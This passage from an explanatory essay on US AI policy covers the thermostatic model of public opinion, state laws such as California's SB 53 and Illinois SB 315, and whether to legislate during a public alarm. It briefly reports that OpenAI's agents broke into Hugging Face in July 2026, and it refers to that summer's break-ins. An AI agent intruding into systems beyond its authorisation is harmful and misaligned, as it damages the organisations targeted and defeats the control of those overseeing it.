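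A new law then raises the rules to 5. The thirty voters who preferred 4 now think the rules go slightly too far, and only 50 voters still want more. No one has become less worried about AI or changed the level of strictness they want. The average R has fallen from 2 to 0 because P rose.

| Situation | Rules (P) | Average preference (P*) | Average R | Voters who want more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 3 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
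| After the law | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Before the law, after an alarm | 3 | 6 | 3 | 80 |
| After the law and the alarm | 5 | 6 | 1 | 50 |

The lower half of the table adds an alarm that makes every voter want rules one point stricter. Under the old rules, the number who want more stays at 80, because the twenty most relaxed voters have only moved from 2 to 3 and are now content. Asking voters "more or less?" therefore misses the change in what they want.

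The model may explain part of the rise in public demand for AI regulation. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said that the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21% said that it had gone too far. In the CNN poll of September 2026, 71% said that the federal government was doing too little. Between the two surveys, President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI, so P fell. Under the model, demand for more rules should then have risen even if Americans' preferences had not changed since 2024. But the two questions were worded differently, and the summer's break-ins may also have raised P*, so nobody can say how much of the 13-point rise each cause explains.

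Wlezien's model assumes that people notice what governments do. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) that the public responds less to policy where national and regional governments share power, because it is harder to tell who is responsible. AI rules in the United States are mostly state laws, and an Ohioan who thinks that Washington does too little has no reason to be satisfied by a statute in California. The model also fits spending better than AI regulation, because a budget can only go up or down. A voter may want stricter testing of AI models and fewer rules on how small firms use them, so "more regulation" does not describe what they want.

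Once a law exists, a legislator who wants to know whether the public supports it should ask people whether they would keep or repeal it, because asking if the government should do more shows only whether they want further action.

### What each alarm left behind

The alarm of 2023 produced an executive order within months and state laws within two to three years.

| Measure | Form | When it was made | Position in early December 2026 |
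|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI | Executive order | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Bill | Passed in August 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Statute | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute | December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | July 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
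| White House Accord | Pledge | September 2026 | First deadline on 31 December |

Biden's order used a law from 1950, the Defense Production Act, to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of their safety tests. Because the order did not need Congress to pass anything, it could be issued soon after the extinction statement, and one signature was enough to end it. Some of what it set up survived, including the renamed testing institute, and in April 2025 Trump's budget office told federal agencies to keep the chief AI officers the order had introduced.

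California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

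SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require auditors or an off switch. Most of the companies it covers had already pledged in Seoul in 2024, in the aftermath of the 2023 alarm, to publish such frameworks. The law made that pledge a legal duty, so complying required little change from them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

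New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation dropped from $10 million to $1 million. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditing was one of the things companies had disliked in SB 1047.

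In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates support for state regulation, because the vote was partly a formality. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for a moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. Senators' objections included the threat to state laws protecting children and musicians, and some Republicans dislike federal interference with the states. The vote came in a fairly quiet period for AI news. The AI Policy Institute's later polling report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that pre-emption, which means overriding state AI laws, was the least popular of the proposals it tested.

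State laws still face pressure from Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration has to win its cases or persuade Congress to vote again.

The White House Accord depends on the companies' goodwill. In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the Accord easier to check than most pledges. In July 2023 seven companies promised Biden's White House that outsiders would test their models before release, without saying how much testing or by when. But a company that misses the Accord's December deadline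 breaks no law, and with the elections over, the White House has less reason to insist.

The statutes are the only measures in the table that have proved able to outlast the news. California's law survived an attempt in Congress to block such laws before it passed and a hostile executive order afterwards. It survived mainly because repealing it would take another vote of both chambers and a governor's signature. It also demands little, so few opponents had a strong motive to try. Public opinion mattered less. None of the three statutes passed in the months of greatest alarm. Illinois legislators usually finish their session in May, so they had probably approved SB 315 before the break-ins. Leaders produced an order and a pledge at the height of the alarms in autumn 2023 and autumn 2026.

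### Whether to legislate during an alarm

The argument for acting quickly begins with the polls on salience. If most Americans already favour safety standards but few vote on them, an alarm adds little support but moves the subject well up the agenda. Legislators have limited time, and in an ordinary month they spend it on prices and health care. When public attention moves on, the people still following the subject are mostly those with money at stake. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025 and has supported candidates from both parties. A few weeks in which voters are watching may be the best chance to pass something such groups oppose.

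The speed of the technology also matters. In a discussion that Mills describes, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, rejected regulating AI one issue at a time. He wanted liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk. His point is strong because a court can only award damages after the harm has happened, and after an extinction there would be no one left to sue.

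Opponents of hasty laws have good evidence too. Alarmed people tend to focus on what they can see. The 20 local bans and moratoriums of November 2026 will not make any AI model safer, because a company can train the same model in another county. They may well be sensible responses to noise and electricity bills, but legislators would be mistaken to treat them as a mandate for AI safety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating them as a national mandate at all, since some areas want the investment. Mamo also admitted the party had no strong answer yet on jobs. Rules on AI-related layoffs are popular in outline, but nobody knows how an inspector would prove that AI caused a layoff.

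A badly designed law can then be hard to remove, as Germany found with its nuclear phase-out, or easy to remove, as Biden's order was. It may also use up public patience. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that in May 2026 two-thirds of Americans already thought government policy would not make sure AI was used appropriately. In the experiments on hopeful and frightening messages, people who doubted that regulation would work were less willing to support it, so a law that visibly failed could make the next one harder to pass.

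California's two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, are the nearest thing to a test of whether it helps to wait before legislating. The law passed after a year's wait was clearer and more acceptable to the main companies it covers, but it was also weaker. SB 53 was in force in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires companies to publish their precautions and report failures, but it could not make them take adequate precautions. Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly ask whether its audits would have found the weakness first, though auditors might have missed it as OpenAI did.

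In 2026, Illinois legislators committed to audits starting in 2028, which leaves two years to decide what auditors should look for and to amend the law if that is still unclear. But two years is a long time in AI, and the delay gives companies that dislike the audits two more legislative sessions to argue against them, probably with fewer voters watching.
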